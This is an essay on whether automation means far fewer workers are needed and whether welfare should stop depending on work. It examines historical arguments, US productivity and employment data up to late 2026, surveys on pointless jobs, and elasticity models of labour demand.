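# Whether automation means far fewer workers are needed, and what follows for welfare tied to work

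## The argument and the terms it uses

Since at least the 1930s, writers have argued that machines make labour so productive that a few people can supply everyone, and that governments should therefore stop tying income support to having or seeking a job. The dispute is partly about whether labour-saving machines cause lasting unemployment, which economists call technological unemployment, or whether displaced workers find other things to do. It is also a moral dispute about what people who receive an income owe to those who produce it. Advances in artificial intelligence have revived both disputes, because machines now do office work as well as factory work.

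### Four versions of the argument

The American architect and inventor Buckminster Fuller gave the strongest short version of the argument. In 1970 he called it a fact that one person in ten thousand can make "a technological breakthrough capable of supporting all the rest", and urged readers to drop "the absolutely specious notion that everybody has to earn a living". The Software Sustainability Institute's *Putting myself out of a job* cites Elizabeth Barlow's article "The New York Magazine Environmental Teach-In" (New York Magazine, 30 March 1970) as the source of these words.

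Fuller said that most adults still had jobs because society keeps inventing them, down to inspectors who inspect other inspectors. If many existing jobs are pointless, a high number of jobs does not refute Fuller's argument. But testing the argument against data then requires deciding which jobs are pointless, and Fuller gave no rule for that.

The ratio is a loose estimate. About a year earlier, in *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth*, Fuller (1969) had proposed a lifetime fellowship for every unemployed person, to do research or simply to think. Fuller guessed then that one fellow in 100,000 would make a breakthrough that more than paid for the other 99,999. The later ratio is ten times as high, and Fuller showed no calculation for either figure. The ratio also doesn't measure how many people have to work. One person may invent a better tractor, but other people still mine the ore and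 assemble, drive and repair the tractor. Fuller's sentence is about the value of invention, so the claim that a few workers can feed and house everyone needs separate evidence.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had looked for such evidence in the First World War. His essay *In Praise of Idleness* appeared in Harper's in October 1932, two years after John Maynard Keynes forecast a fifteen-hour week. Russell wrote that huge numbers of people left ordinary production during the war to fight, make munitions or staff government offices, yet unskilled wage-earners on the Allied side lived better than before or since. In his view, borrowing could not explain this, because nobody can eat a loaf that does not yet exist. That is true of the world as a whole, but a single country can buy loaves abroad on credit, as Britain did.

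Russell then imagined that the people who make the world's pins work eight hours a day, and that an invention lets them make twice as many. Pins are already so cheap that a lower price would hardly increase sales. Russell thought a sensible society would cut the pin-makers' day to four hours, whereas the actual one keeps the eight-hour day, bankrupts some employers and puts half the pin-makers out of work. Russell was less radical than Fuller about income, and kept the duty to work while reducing it. He thought it unjust to consume more than one produced, and that four hours' work a day should entitle a person to "the necessities and elementary comforts of life".

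On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent US President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about upheavals in weaponry, human rights and production. The committee called the upheaval in production "cybernation", the pairing of computers with self-regulating machines. It argued that such systems could produce almost without limit while using less and less labour, and that this was breaking the traditional link between jobs and incomes.

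The signers pointed out that output per hour had grown by an average of more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, while official unemployment stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. They thought the official rate understated unemployment because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and they estimated that over 8 million people wanted jobs, against 4 million in the statistics. The employment rate, the share of adults in paid work, does not have this gap, although it also falls when more people study or retire. However, three years is a short period, and these three followed a recession, so the figures fit a slow recovery about as well as they fit a revolution.

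The committee wanted society to guarantee everyone enough to live on, whether or not they had a job. This "unqualified right to an income" would replace unemployment insurance, relief and the other existing schemes. The committee also asked for public works during the transition, and estimated that each billion dollars spent on them per year would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs. Two of the signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, dissented in a footnote, expecting machines to take the new conventional jobs too.

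Three decades later the American writer Jeremy Rifkin (1995), in *The End of Work*, predicted a steady and inevitable decline of jobs as computers replaced people in almost every industry. *The Alternative to Welfare*, adapted from the book, proposed a "social wage" for permanently unemployed people on condition that they retrain and take community jobs in non-profit organisations. A value-added tax of five to seven per cent on non-essential goods and services would help to pay for it. Elon University's summary of the forecast, which draws on a 1995 New York Times article, also lists a 30-hour week and tax credits for volunteering among the proposals.

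All four believed that machines could produce abundance, but they reached different conclusions about welfare. Fuller and the 1964 committee wanted to separate income from work, Russell wanted to loosen the link between them, and Rifkin wanted to link income to a different kind of work.

### From production to income in three steps

As a chain of reasoning, the argument runs like this:

1. A few workers can produce enough for everyone.
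2. So the economy needs far less paid labour.
3. So income support should not depend on having or seeking a job.

The claim that a few people can produce enough is about production, usually measured by labour productivity, or output per hour worked. It implies far less paid labour only if people go on wanting roughly what they buy now. Otherwise, the gain in output per hour could go into more goods instead of fewer hours. Moving from less labour to unconditional income support also requires a policy judgement, that it makes sense to demand a job search only where the economy has a use for the searcher. Someone can accept that jobs are vanishing and still prefer Russell's shorter day, Rifkin's community service or plain public works.

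In *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, the philosopher Katharina Nieswandt (2020) sets out what she calls the "UBI-after-work argument", where UBI stands for universal basic income. Its premises are that automation will make most human work superfluous and that society should support superfluous workers. It concludes that some of the gains from the automated economy should fund a UBI.

Nieswandt's argument differs from the three-step version in three ways. Its first premise combines a claim about what machines can do with a claim about how much work is left for people, and economists tend to dispute the link between the two. That premise is also a forecast, whereas Fuller thought the breakthrough point had already arrived. Finally, Nieswandt argues for a basic income, which is a regular cash payment to every person with no test of means or work. (Nieswandt would add that it must cover basic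 needs, so that anything smaller is only a top-up to other income.) The three-step argument is only against the work test, so a government could satisfy it by dropping every job-search rule while still paying benefits only to the poor.

Nieswandt rejects the forecast, mainly because she thinks competing firms use better machines to expand output rather than to shed workers. She also called it a bold assumption that AI could do any task a person can, and cited a consensus that it would stay confined to narrow, repetitive tasks. The general-purpose systems of 2026 have made that consensus out of date. She concludes that the premise about support fails too. That seems too quick to me if the premise is read modestly, since a town whose only mill automates has superfluous workers even if the country as a whole does not.

 

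### Three meanings of "needed"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "needed". It can mean the labour requirement, which is the hours of work it takes to produce a given amount of output with a given technology. The biologist Paul Ehrlich used it this way in the same 1970 article as Fuller, when he proposed finding out how much national product the country "really needs" and producing that much in a relaxed way. It can also mean labour demand, which is the hours of work employers want to hire at a given wage. Or it can mean the number of jobs that pay enough to live on, which is probably what a person looking for work means.

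The labour needed per unit and the total labour needed can move in opposite directions. For example, a workshop makes 1,000 chairs a year at ten hours each, and a new machine that costs almost nothing cuts the time to five hours. In this example, labour is the only other cost, the hourly wage does not change, and competition halves the price of a chair.

| | Before the machine | After, if 1,050 chairs sell | After, if 3,000 chairs sell |
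|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per chair | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Hours to make the original 1,000 chairs | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Hours the workshop hires | 10,000 | 5,250 | 15,000 |

The labour requirement for the original 1,000 chairs halves whatever happens to sales. Labour demand nearly halves if sales barely change, as in Russell's pin trade, but rises by half if sales triple. The workshop uses the same number of hours as before if sales double to 2,000 chairs.

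Whether automation reduces the hours of work hired depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales of a good rise when its price falls by one per cent. Write $h$ for the hours per chair and $e$ for the elasticity, and suppose $e$ is the same at every price. Sales are then proportional to $h^{-e}$, so the hours hired, which are hours per chair times chairs sold, are proportional to $h^{1-e}$. When $h$ falls, hours hired go up if $e$ is above 1 and down if it is below 1. Russell picked a good with an elasticity close to zero. Customers who pay less for chairs also have money left over, and the businesses that sell them something else may start hiring.

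The number of jobs that pay enough to live on can fall even as total hours of work rise. Suppose a workshop uses a machine so simple that anyone can run it, and the wage drops from 20 dollars an hour to 9 in a town where a worker needs 15 to get by. The workshop might then hire workers for more hours than ever while offering no jobs that pay enough to live on.

Economists call the assumption that the total amount of work is fixed the lump-of-labour fallacy. Russell rebutted a version of it in the essay that contains his pin example. He argued that a person who takes a job does not deprive others of a living, because people usually spend what they earn, and their spending employs others. The three-step argument commits the fallacy if it goes straight from "a few can make what we now consume" to "only a few will have jobs". It avoids the fallacy if it gives a reason why the total will not grow,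 for example that buyers will want no more, or that machines will do the new work too, as Theobald and Boggs argued. Pointing out the fallacy removes one reason to expect job losses, but it does not show that new jobs will appear, or where, or at what pay.

### Welfare that depends on work

Work-based welfare is income support that depends on having a job, looking for one or taking part in work activities. The mildest form is the job-search condition, under which claimants must show that they are applying for jobs and often must accept a suitable offer. A work requirement goes further, ending or cutting a benefit unless the recipient proves a set amount of work, job search or training, such as 80 hours a month. Sanctions are the penalties for breaking these rules, and they withhold some or all of a person's benefit. Wage top-ups instead reward work by adding to the income of people in low-paid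 jobs, and people without earnings get nothing from them. A government could abolish sanctions and keep wage top-ups, so "ending work conditions" can mean different reforms.

One reason for tying welfare to work is to encourage people to work. Nieswandt describes the fear, which she traces to a 2019 book by Enste, that too many people would stop working if they received a basic income before machines could replace them. This reason is weaker under job scarcity, when people seeking work clearly outnumber vacancies, so that one person's extra searching mainly takes a job from someone else. Job scarcity is distinct from automation, since a recession can cause it without any new machines, and an economy full of new machines can be short of workers.

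Fairness to taxpayers is another reason for tying welfare to work. Nieswandt reports that most people accept state payments only for those who have no other option, and see anything else as free-riding. High productivity makes each claimant cheaper to support, but if a shrinking group of workers has to support everyone else, those workers may feel the unfairness more sharply. Russell's four-hour day avoids that problem by sharing the remaining work among more people.

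Conditions on welfare also limit its cost, since fewer people claim it, though checking on claimants costs money too. A richer economy can afford a larger welfare bill, but whether its government can collect the money depends on whom it taxes. The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits. If machines do more of the production and the labour share falls, taxes on pay bring in less, and the owners of the machines have to make up the difference.

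## Productivity, hours and employment in national statistics

Governments have measured the quantities in the first two steps of the argument for decades. Step 1 is a claim about output per hour, step 2 is a claim about how much labour employers will hire, and one equation connects them:

$$\text{employment rate} = \frac{\text{output per head}}{\text{output per hour} \times \text{hours per worker}}$$

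Dividing annual output per adult by annual output per worker gives the number of workers per adult, which is the employment rate. The calculation uses adults rather than the whole population because the employment rate covers only adults.

The equation is true by definition and predicts nothing by itself, but it shows when step 2 follows from step 1. If output per hour quadruples, the employment rate falls to a quarter of its previous level only if output per head and hours per worker do not change.

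### Where the extra output went

The table applies the equation to the United States in 1950 and in 2025, the latest full year. Real gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything produced in the country, comes from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and is in 2017 dollars. The counts of adults, workers and hours come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). All the numbers are approximate.

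| | 1950 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | $2.46 trillion | $23.8 trillion | 9.7 |
| Civilians aged 16 and over | 105 million | 274 million | 2.6 |
| Output per adult | $23,400 | $86,900 | 3.7 |
| Paid hours per week | 39.8 | 33.7 | 0.85 |
| Paid hours per year | 2,070 | 1,750 | 0.85 |
| Output per hour | $20.20 | $83.10 | 4.1 |
| Employment rate | 56.1% | 59.7% | 1.06 |

The equation gives 23,400 ÷ (20.20 × 2,070), or 56 per cent, for 1950 and 86,900 ÷ (83.10 × 1,750), or 60 per cent, for 2025. The weekly hours are those of production and nonsupervisory employees in private firms, because that BLS series goes back furthest. The series leaves out managers, civil servants and the self-employed, so output per hour could be off by several per cent.

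Output per hour rose about fourfold, and the employment rate also rose. Americans took nearly all of the gain as more goods and services. Average paid work across all adults, including those without jobs, fell only from about 22 hours a week to about 20.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in businesses outside farming has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since 1947, which compounds to about fivefold since 1950. The whole-economy figure is lower mainly because it includes government, where statisticians mostly value output by what it costs to produce and so record little productivity growth.

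The employment rate has stayed steady because a rise in women's employment roughly offset a fall in men's. Between 1950 and 2025, the share of men with jobs fell from about 82 to about 65 per cent, while the share of women with jobs rose from about 32 to about 55 per cent. Earlier retirement, longer schooling and disability account for much of the fall among men, so that fall alone does not show that step 2 has come true.

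### How many hours would buy the 1950 standard of living

By the same figures, American output per adult in 1950 was 27 per cent of what it is now. If the same share of adults worked as today, a week of about nine hours would therefore be enough to live as Americans did then. Measuring output per person of any age gives just under eight hours, because there were more children per adult in 1950. Alternatively, the country could keep the present working week and employ about one adult in six.

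Step 1 is true in a moderate form. The United States in 1950 was among the richest countries in the world, and a sixth of today's adults could match its output. But one in six is far more than Fuller's one in ten thousand, and the calculation leaves out several important factors.

One complication is that the quality of goods has changed. Nobody sells the 1950 basket of goods any more, and few people would want it. About a third of American homes then lacked full indoor plumbing, and in most places it would now be illegal to build one like that. But a household with a 1950 income today could buy medicines and a telephone that were not available in 1950 at any price. Statisticians try to account for better quality when they adjust for inflation, but they do it badly for new goods. If they understate the improvement, people could match the well-being of 1950 with even less than nine hours of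 work.

Imports have the opposite effect. In 1950 American factories made most of the clothes and radios that Americans bought. Workers abroad now make most of their clothes and electronics, and the calculation leaves out those workers' hours. It does include the hours spent on exports, which pay for most US imports, but in recent years imports have exceeded exports by about 3 per cent of GDP. A worldwide equivalent of the four-to-one gain would need a separate calculation.

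The average also covers very different kinds of work. A farm or a factory needs far fewer hours per unit than in 1950, but cutting hair and looking after small children take about as long as they did then. Services now employ most workers, partly because their hours per unit have fallen so little. The share of people over 65 has risen from about 8 to about 18 per cent of the population, and they need more care. A nine-hour week would be awkward for work that takes long training, since a hospital would have to train four surgeons to get the hours one works now.

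### Direct and indirect work in food

People who defend step 1 often point to farming, where a tiny share of workers feeds everyone else. In 1950 about 12 per cent of employed Americans worked in agriculture. In 2022 farms provided 2.6 million jobs, or 1.2 per cent of the total, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) note *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment* (Kassel 2023).

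Farming, food and related industries together accounted for 22.1 million US jobs, or 10.4 per cent of the total, with between seven and eight jobs off the farm for every job on it. Output is split in a similar way. Farms contributed about $222 billion of the roughly $1,537 billion that these industries added to US GDP in 2023, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*.

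A count of farmers understates the labour needed to produce food because many tasks have moved off the farm. A farmer in 1900 bred the horses that pulled the plough, grew their feed, saved seed and often killed the pigs. Today factory workers build the tractor, refinery workers make its fuel, and packing-plant workers slaughter the pigs. Some of the fall in farm labour is a real saving, and the rest is work now done in other industries.

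Economists deal with this by counting direct and indirect labour together. The total labour in a loaf is the hours that bakers work on it, plus the total labour in the flour, the oven and the electricity, each of which has inputs of its own. Write $l$ for the list of direct hours per unit of each good, and $A$ for the table of how much of each good goes into making each other good. Then the list of total hours per unit, $v$, satisfies

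$$v = l + vA, \quad \text{so} \quad v = l(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Wassily Leontief developed this method, called input-output analysis, in the 1930s. Someone who says that one per cent of workers feed the country has looked at one entry in $l$ and ignored the rest of the sum.

A July 2026 summary from the USDA Economic Research Service estimated that the businesses supplying farms, directly or through other suppliers, supported 1.56 million jobs, or 1.28 per cent of private-sector employment. Farming, fishing and forestry themselves had 0.88 per cent, or about 1.1 million jobs. That is far below Kassel's count of 2.6 million, probably because it leaves out self-employed farmers. By Kassel's count, more people work on farms than in the businesses that supply them, but total pay at the suppliers was nearly three times that of farm employees. The estimate of supplier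 jobs covers only the US, so it leaves out the people who produced imported supplies, which made up about 8 per cent of the total value.

Most food-system jobs, though, come after the harvest. In another data set, which the USDA Economic Research Service uses to trace food from farm to consumer, growing crops and raising livestock each accounted for less than 5 per cent of food-system employment in every year from 2010 to 2023, and food processing for 9 or 10 per cent. At least four-fifths was in other stages, such as transport, shops and restaurants.

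The 10.4 per cent figure overstates the labour needed to feed Americans, because it includes clothing and leather factories, forestry, and restaurants and bars, which provide more than half of the jobs. Without restaurants and bars people would still eat, but they would spend more unpaid hours cooking. Feeding the country therefore probably takes around one job in twenty, which is several times the farm share but still small. Households have used the saving to buy other things, and in 2024 they spent only 12.9 per cent of their budgets on food, including restaurant meals.

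### Why the working week did not fall to fifteen hours

In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that by 2030 the standard of living in the leading economies would be four to eight times as high. He thought people would take most of the gains as free time, and that a fifteen-hour week would be enough to satisfy their urge to work. US output per person is already nearly eight times its 1930 level, in line with his forecast, but the average American job still takes about 34 hours a week.

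Timo Boppart and Per Krusell found in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (2020) that hours worked in the United States and other rich countries have fallen by a little under half a per cent a year, a rate that halves them in about 150 years. If a typical week in 1930 was 48 hours, a fall of 0.45 per cent a year would bring it to about 31 hours in 2030. Reaching fifteen hours by then would have taken a fall of more than one per cent a year.

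Economists explain the slow fall in working hours by two effects of higher pay. If someone works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour and their hourly pay doubles, an hour off means giving up $40 instead of $20, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). But they can now earn the old $800 in 20 hours, and richer people usually want more free time as well as more goods, which is a reason to work less (the income effect). If the two effects are equally strong, hours don't change, however productive people become.

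Boppart and Krusell showed that the data fit a model in which the income effect is slightly stronger than the substitution effect. Hours then fall at a constant fraction of the rate of productivity growth. If output per hour grows by 2 per cent a year and hours fall by 0.45 per cent, then hours are roughly proportional to $w^{-0.2}$, where $w$ is output per hour. A fourfold rise in $w$ would cut a 40-hour week to about 30 hours, so people would take most of the gain as goods. In this model, the labour needed to produce any fixed basket of goods falls steeply while hours fall slowly, which is close to what the US table shows. The model describes how people have behaved while their own work paid for what they bought, and it may not hold if that changes.

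Keynes also considered only the working week. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, in *The 15-Hour Week* (2022), estimated how many hours of leisure and housework a person in Britain could expect over a lifetime. The total rose by about 60 per cent between 1931 and 2011, which Crafts thinks is more than Keynes would have expected. Most of the increase came from living longer and spending many more years in retirement. The need to save for those years is one reason people work more than fifteen hours a week before they retire.

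Crafts's result matters for the argument about welfare because rich countries have already used part of their productivity gains to support a large group, pensioners, without asking them to look for work. Pensioners qualify by age and, in most systems, past contributions, not because the economy has no use for them.

Economists disagree about why people did not cut the working week further. The most obvious reason is that people wanted to buy more, a desire Keynes expected to fade. In his 1930 essay, he distinguished needs that people feel whatever others have from needs they feel only because they want to be ahead of others, and conceded that the second kind might never be satisfied. New products add to both kinds. Few people in 1930 wanted air travel or a hip replacement, but most of those who can now afford them buy them.

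The movement of women into paid work is another part of the explanation. Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis, in *A Century of Work and Leisure* (2009), found that the average hours of prime-age Americans hardly changed over the twentieth century, because women's paid hours rose by as much as men's fell. They also counted housework and schooling, and concluded that leisure per person was about the same as in 1900. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst, in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007), found that leisure rose by six to nine hours a week for men and four to eight for women between 1965 and 2003. The two studies start at different dates and classify some activities differently, so the answer depends partly on whether child care counts as work.

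Two explanations for why people work more than Keynes predicted rely on inequality. Benjamin Friedman argues in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2017) that Keynes was right about average income but overlooked its distribution. Median income has grown much more slowly than the average, so most families never became rich enough to choose a short week. Richard Freeman argues in "Why Do We Work More Than Keynes Expected?" (2008) that large pay gaps make long hours worthwhile, because working an extra evening may lead to a promotion.

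Friedman's explanation implies that the people who work longest should mainly be those with low pay, while Freeman's implies that they should be those with a lot to gain. Peter Kuhn and Fernando Lozano, in *The Expanding Workweek?* (2008), found that the share of American men who regularly worked more than 48 hours rose after 1980, and rose most among the highly educated and well paid. This supports Freeman's explanation for people at the top. Friedman's may still be right for families in the middle, who could not easily live on half their pay.

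Tyler Cowen stresses in *Big Business* (2019) that many people like having a job for the company, the status and the chance to do something well. If he is right, people would keep some paid work even if they did not need the money, and Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour week was partly based on a misunderstanding of why people work. Institutions also affect hours. German workers average roughly 1,340 hours a year against about 1,800 for Americans, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The two countries have much the same technology, but their holidays, part-time work, taxes and union agreements differ. Productivity therefore limits what a country can produce in a given number of hours, but leaves it a wide choice of how many hours to work.

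### The US labour market in late 2026

Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) tabulates the BLS figures for November, published on 4 December 2026. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent, below the 1950 average of 5.3 per cent. The employment rate was 59.3 per cent, and participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 61.8 per cent. The average private-sector workweek was 34.4 hours, and payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs. This does not resemble an economy that has stopped needing workers, but low unemployment is weaker evidence of demand for workers than it looks.

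The BLS counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks and could start a job, or are waiting for an employer to recall them from a layoff. When an unemployed person gives up looking, they leave the labour force and the unemployment rate falls. In October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 7.07 million people were unemployed in a labour force of 170.68 million, a rate of 4.14 per cent. In November the labour force shrank by 178,000. If all of those people had been unemployed and had stopped looking, the rate would have fallen to 4.04 per cent. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) gives the actual rate as 4.03 per cent, so nearly all of the fall could have happened without anyone finding a job.

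That is why Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, wrote in *A weakening labor market* that unemployment had fallen for the "wrong" reasons. She also noted that the employment rate had not moved. But the same figures would appear if demand for labour were healthy and the people who left the labour force had retired or gone abroad. One month's figures also prove little, because the BLS estimates that employment in its household survey has to change by about 650,000 in a month to be statistically significant.

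Migration makes the second reading more plausible than usual. In *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), economists at the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute project that between 340,000 and 890,000 more people will leave the United States than arrive in 2026. At the midpoint of that range, the population would shrink for the first time in over a century, according to Brown's *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time* (2026). A country with few new workers needs few new jobs. Payrolls grew by an average of 47,000 a month from September to November, a pace that would have looked like the start of a recession a decade ago. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, that by most estimates this was enough to stop unemployment from rising (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026).

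Berger explains that the one-year fall of a million in the labour force, cited in some reports, is mostly a statistical break. Each January the BLS adopts new population estimates without correcting the earlier months, so the levels before and after are not comparable. An experimental BLS series that corrects them shows the labour force growing by 337,000, about a third of the previous year's growth.

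Economists drew opposite conclusions from the November report. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called it "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union saw an economy stuck in "low hire, low fire", in which employers keep their staff but rarely hire.

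Wages can help choose between these readings. If employers were competing for scarce workers, pay growth should be speeding up. Annual growth in hourly earnings slowed from 3.9 per cent in November 2025 to 3.0 per cent a year later, which counts against Weinberg. But 80.7 per cent of people aged 25 to 54 had jobs, not far below the record of 81.9 per cent in April 2000. Retirement and college have little effect on this age group's employment rate, so it is probably the best single number for judging step 2.

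The hidden unemployment that the Triple Revolution committee complained of in 1964 still exists, but it was apparently more common then, before six decades of automation. In October 2026, 7.1 million people were unemployed, another 6.0 million outside the labour force said they wanted a job, and 4.8 million were working part time because they could not get full-time hours. The first two groups make up roughly 7 per cent of everyone who has or wants a job, compared with about 10 or 11 per cent on the committee's numbers.

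### Productivity growth and the labour share

Growth in output per hour, meanwhile, has sped up. In early November the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that productivity outside farming had risen at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter and by 2.1 per cent over the year (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). On 8 December it raised those figures to 4.9 and 2.4 per cent. Output grew while total hours worked stayed the same. Quarterly rates vary widely, and the BLS (2026) had put the second quarter's at only 1.4 per cent. The average since the end of 2019 is steadier, at 2.3 per cent a year, which is well above the 1.5 per cent average from 2007 to 2019 but only just above the average since 1947.

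Productivity growth of 2.3 per cent a year is typical of the last eighty years, during which the employment rate held up. Growth may now be speeding up, but that would take several more quarters to show in national figures. Those figures can also hide job losses in particular occupations, which studies of AI and hiring examine.

The labour share, the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, has moved much more clearly in the direction the argument predicts. For US businesses outside farming, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 53.8 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, then a record low. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year to that quarter, hourly pay and benefits rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent.

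So American workers are still needed, in that employers hire about as many hours as before, but workers receive a smaller share of what they help to produce. Economists dispute how much of the decline comes from automation and how much from other causes, such as the growing share of the economy held by a few very profitable firms that employ relatively few people. Whatever the cause, the decline bears more on step 3 than on step 2, because a high employment rate shows that jobs exist but not that their pay spreads the gains from technology widely.

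### Whether many jobs are pointless

Fuller's answer to employment statistics was that society invents jobs to keep people busy. The anthropologist David Graeber made the modern version of this claim in a 2013 magazine essay and in his book *Bullshit Jobs* (2018). He argued that technology had made possible the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted, but that companies and governments had instead created layers of administrators, lobbyists, corporate lawyers and managers whose work nobody would miss. He counted a job as pointless if even the person doing it could not justify its existence but had to pretend otherwise.

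This claim is stronger than Fuller's because it can be checked by asking workers. Graeber relied largely on a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37 per cent of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. Half said it did, and the rest did not know. He thought the true waste was greater, because cleaners and technicians with useful skills spend their days serving offices full of people with pointless jobs.

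Academic studies with larger samples have found much lower shares. *Socially Useless Jobs* (Robert Dur and Max van Lent, 2019) used four rounds of an international survey between 1989 and 2015, covering about 100,000 workers in 47 countries. *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell, 2021) used a European survey of working conditions, and *'Bullshit' After All?* (Simon Walo, 2023) used a smaller American survey. The surveys differ in both their wording and their results.

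| Survey | What workers judged | Answers counted as "useless" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain, 2015 | Whether their job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | No | 37% |
| Walo, United States, 2015 | How often their work gives a feeling of having a positive impact on community and society | Rarely or never | 19% |
| Dur and van Lent, 47 countries, 1989–2015 | Whether their job is useful to society | Disagree or strongly disagree | 8% |
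| Soffia and colleagues, Europe, 2015 | How often they have the feeling of doing useful work | Rarely or never | 5% |

Fewer people say their job is useful when the survey question sets a higher standard. An accountant may feel useful because clients need the accounts, and still say no when a pollster asks whether the job contributes to the world. In Dur and van Lent's data, 8 per cent disagreed that their job was useful and another 17 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed, so the result is between 8 and 25 per cent, depending on how the undecided are counted.

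The evidence is against Graeber's further claim that the problem was growing. Dur and van Lent found no trend over 26 years, and Soffia and colleagues found that the share of workers who saw their jobs as useless fell from 7.8 per cent in 2005 to 4.8 per cent in 2015. They also found that clerical and administrative workers were less likely to call their work useless than cleaners and refuse collectors, whose jobs Graeber regarded as plainly necessary. People who felt disrespected by their managers were more likely to feel that their work was useless, and Soffia and colleagues conclude that bad treatment explains the feeling better than pointless tasks do. Walo, however, found some support for Graeber: even after allowing for working conditions, Americans in finance, sales and some other occupations that he had singled out were much more likely than others to see their jobs as useless.

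These answers can establish only so much. Workers know their own tasks better than anyone, so a person who says that nobody reads the reports is probably right. But most people do not see where their work ends up, and may underrate it as a result. A clerk who checks forms, for example, may never meet the customer whom the check protected. Others have reason to overrate their work, since it is unpleasant to admit that one's working life is a waste. These errors go in opposite directions, and nobody knows their size.

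The surveys also ask about usefulness to society, whereas step 2 is about whether employers need the work. Employers competing with each other may need work that does society no good. If one company hires a lawyer to sue its rival, the rival has to hire one too, and both lawyers may honestly say that the world would be no worse without them. Yet each company needs its lawyer as long as the other has one. Such jobs are wasteful, but employers have real incentives to keep them, and they will last until someone changes the rules of the contest. Better machines may only make each side more effective against the other.

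If a government abolished every job whose holder calls it useless, and none of those people found another, the US employment rate would fall from 59 per cent to about 55 per cent using Dur and van Lent's figure of 8 per cent, or to about 37 per cent using the YouGov figure. The larger fall would be vast, but more than a third of adults would still be at work.

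## Models in which machines take over some tasks

About the same share of American adults is employed as in 1950, although output per hour has quadrupled. Economic models offer reasons why employment has held up and describe conditions under which it would not. They start with how a firm responds when a machine halves the labour needed to make its product.

### The shoe factory

Nieswandt imagines a shoe factory where 100 workers on eight-hour shifts make 2,000 pairs a day, at twelve minutes a shoe. The owner then comes across UneekBot, a robot that the shoe company Keen and the robotics firm House of Design presented in 2017. It stitches a shoe in six minutes, while a worker spends six minutes on the final touches to the previous one. Labour per pair halves, and the owner has three options:

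- Keep all 100 workers, cut the shift to four hours for the same pay, and make 2,000 pairs.
- Dismiss 50 workers and make 2,000 pairs.
- Keep all 100 workers on eight-hour shifts and make 4,000 pairs.

The owner will not choose the four-hour shift, because it costs twice as much in wages as dismissing half the staff and brings in no more money. Nieswandt expects the owner to prefer making more shoes to cutting staff, because profit is the margin on each pair times the number of pairs sold, so selling twice as many pairs at the same margin doubles the profit.

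A generous owner or a workers' cooperative could not keep the four-hour day for long either. Rivals with eight-hour shifts would make each pair at half the wage cost and undercut them. Nieswandt therefore thinks shorter hours come only from laws that bind every firm, and credits the eight-hour day to strikes and unions rather than to the steam engine.

Nieswandt mentions two complications and then sets them aside. If the market is already saturated, the owner will dismiss workers after all. And the doubled profit is temporary, because the price of shoes usually halves once rivals buy the robot too. But these complications determine the outcome. The profit motive gives each owner a reason to expand, and one factory can double its sales by taking customers from the others. All the factories together, however, can sell twice as many shoes only if people buy twice as many.

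### How much more people buy

The missing quantity is the price elasticity of demand. James Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) applies the relation from the chair workshop to whole industries, assuming that labour is the only cost and that firms compete. If output per hour rises by a factor $a$ and the elasticity is $e$, the number of workers is multiplied by $a^{e-1}$.

For the shoe industry $a$ is 2, and for every 100 workers it had before the robot the results are:

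| Elasticity | Pairs sold per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2,830 | 71 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 5,660 | 141 |

Nieswandt expects 100 workers to make 4,000 pairs, which is what happens when the elasticity is exactly 1, but competition alone does not make it 1.

The formula also needs wages, incomes and working hours to stay the same, and the elasticity to be the same at every price. The assumption that labour is the only cost matters a lot. If leather, rent and machines make up half the price, halving the labour cuts the price by only a quarter, and the elasticity has to be about 2.4 for the factories to keep all their workers. (Some of the missing jobs would then turn up in tanneries and robot firms.)

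A larger productivity gain magnifies whichever effect the elasticity produces, so it can increase either job losses or job growth. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI raised productivity by 15 to 30 per cent in most experiments in real workplaces. If a gain of 30 per cent applied to a whole occupation, employment would fall by 12 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 14 per cent with an elasticity of 1.5.

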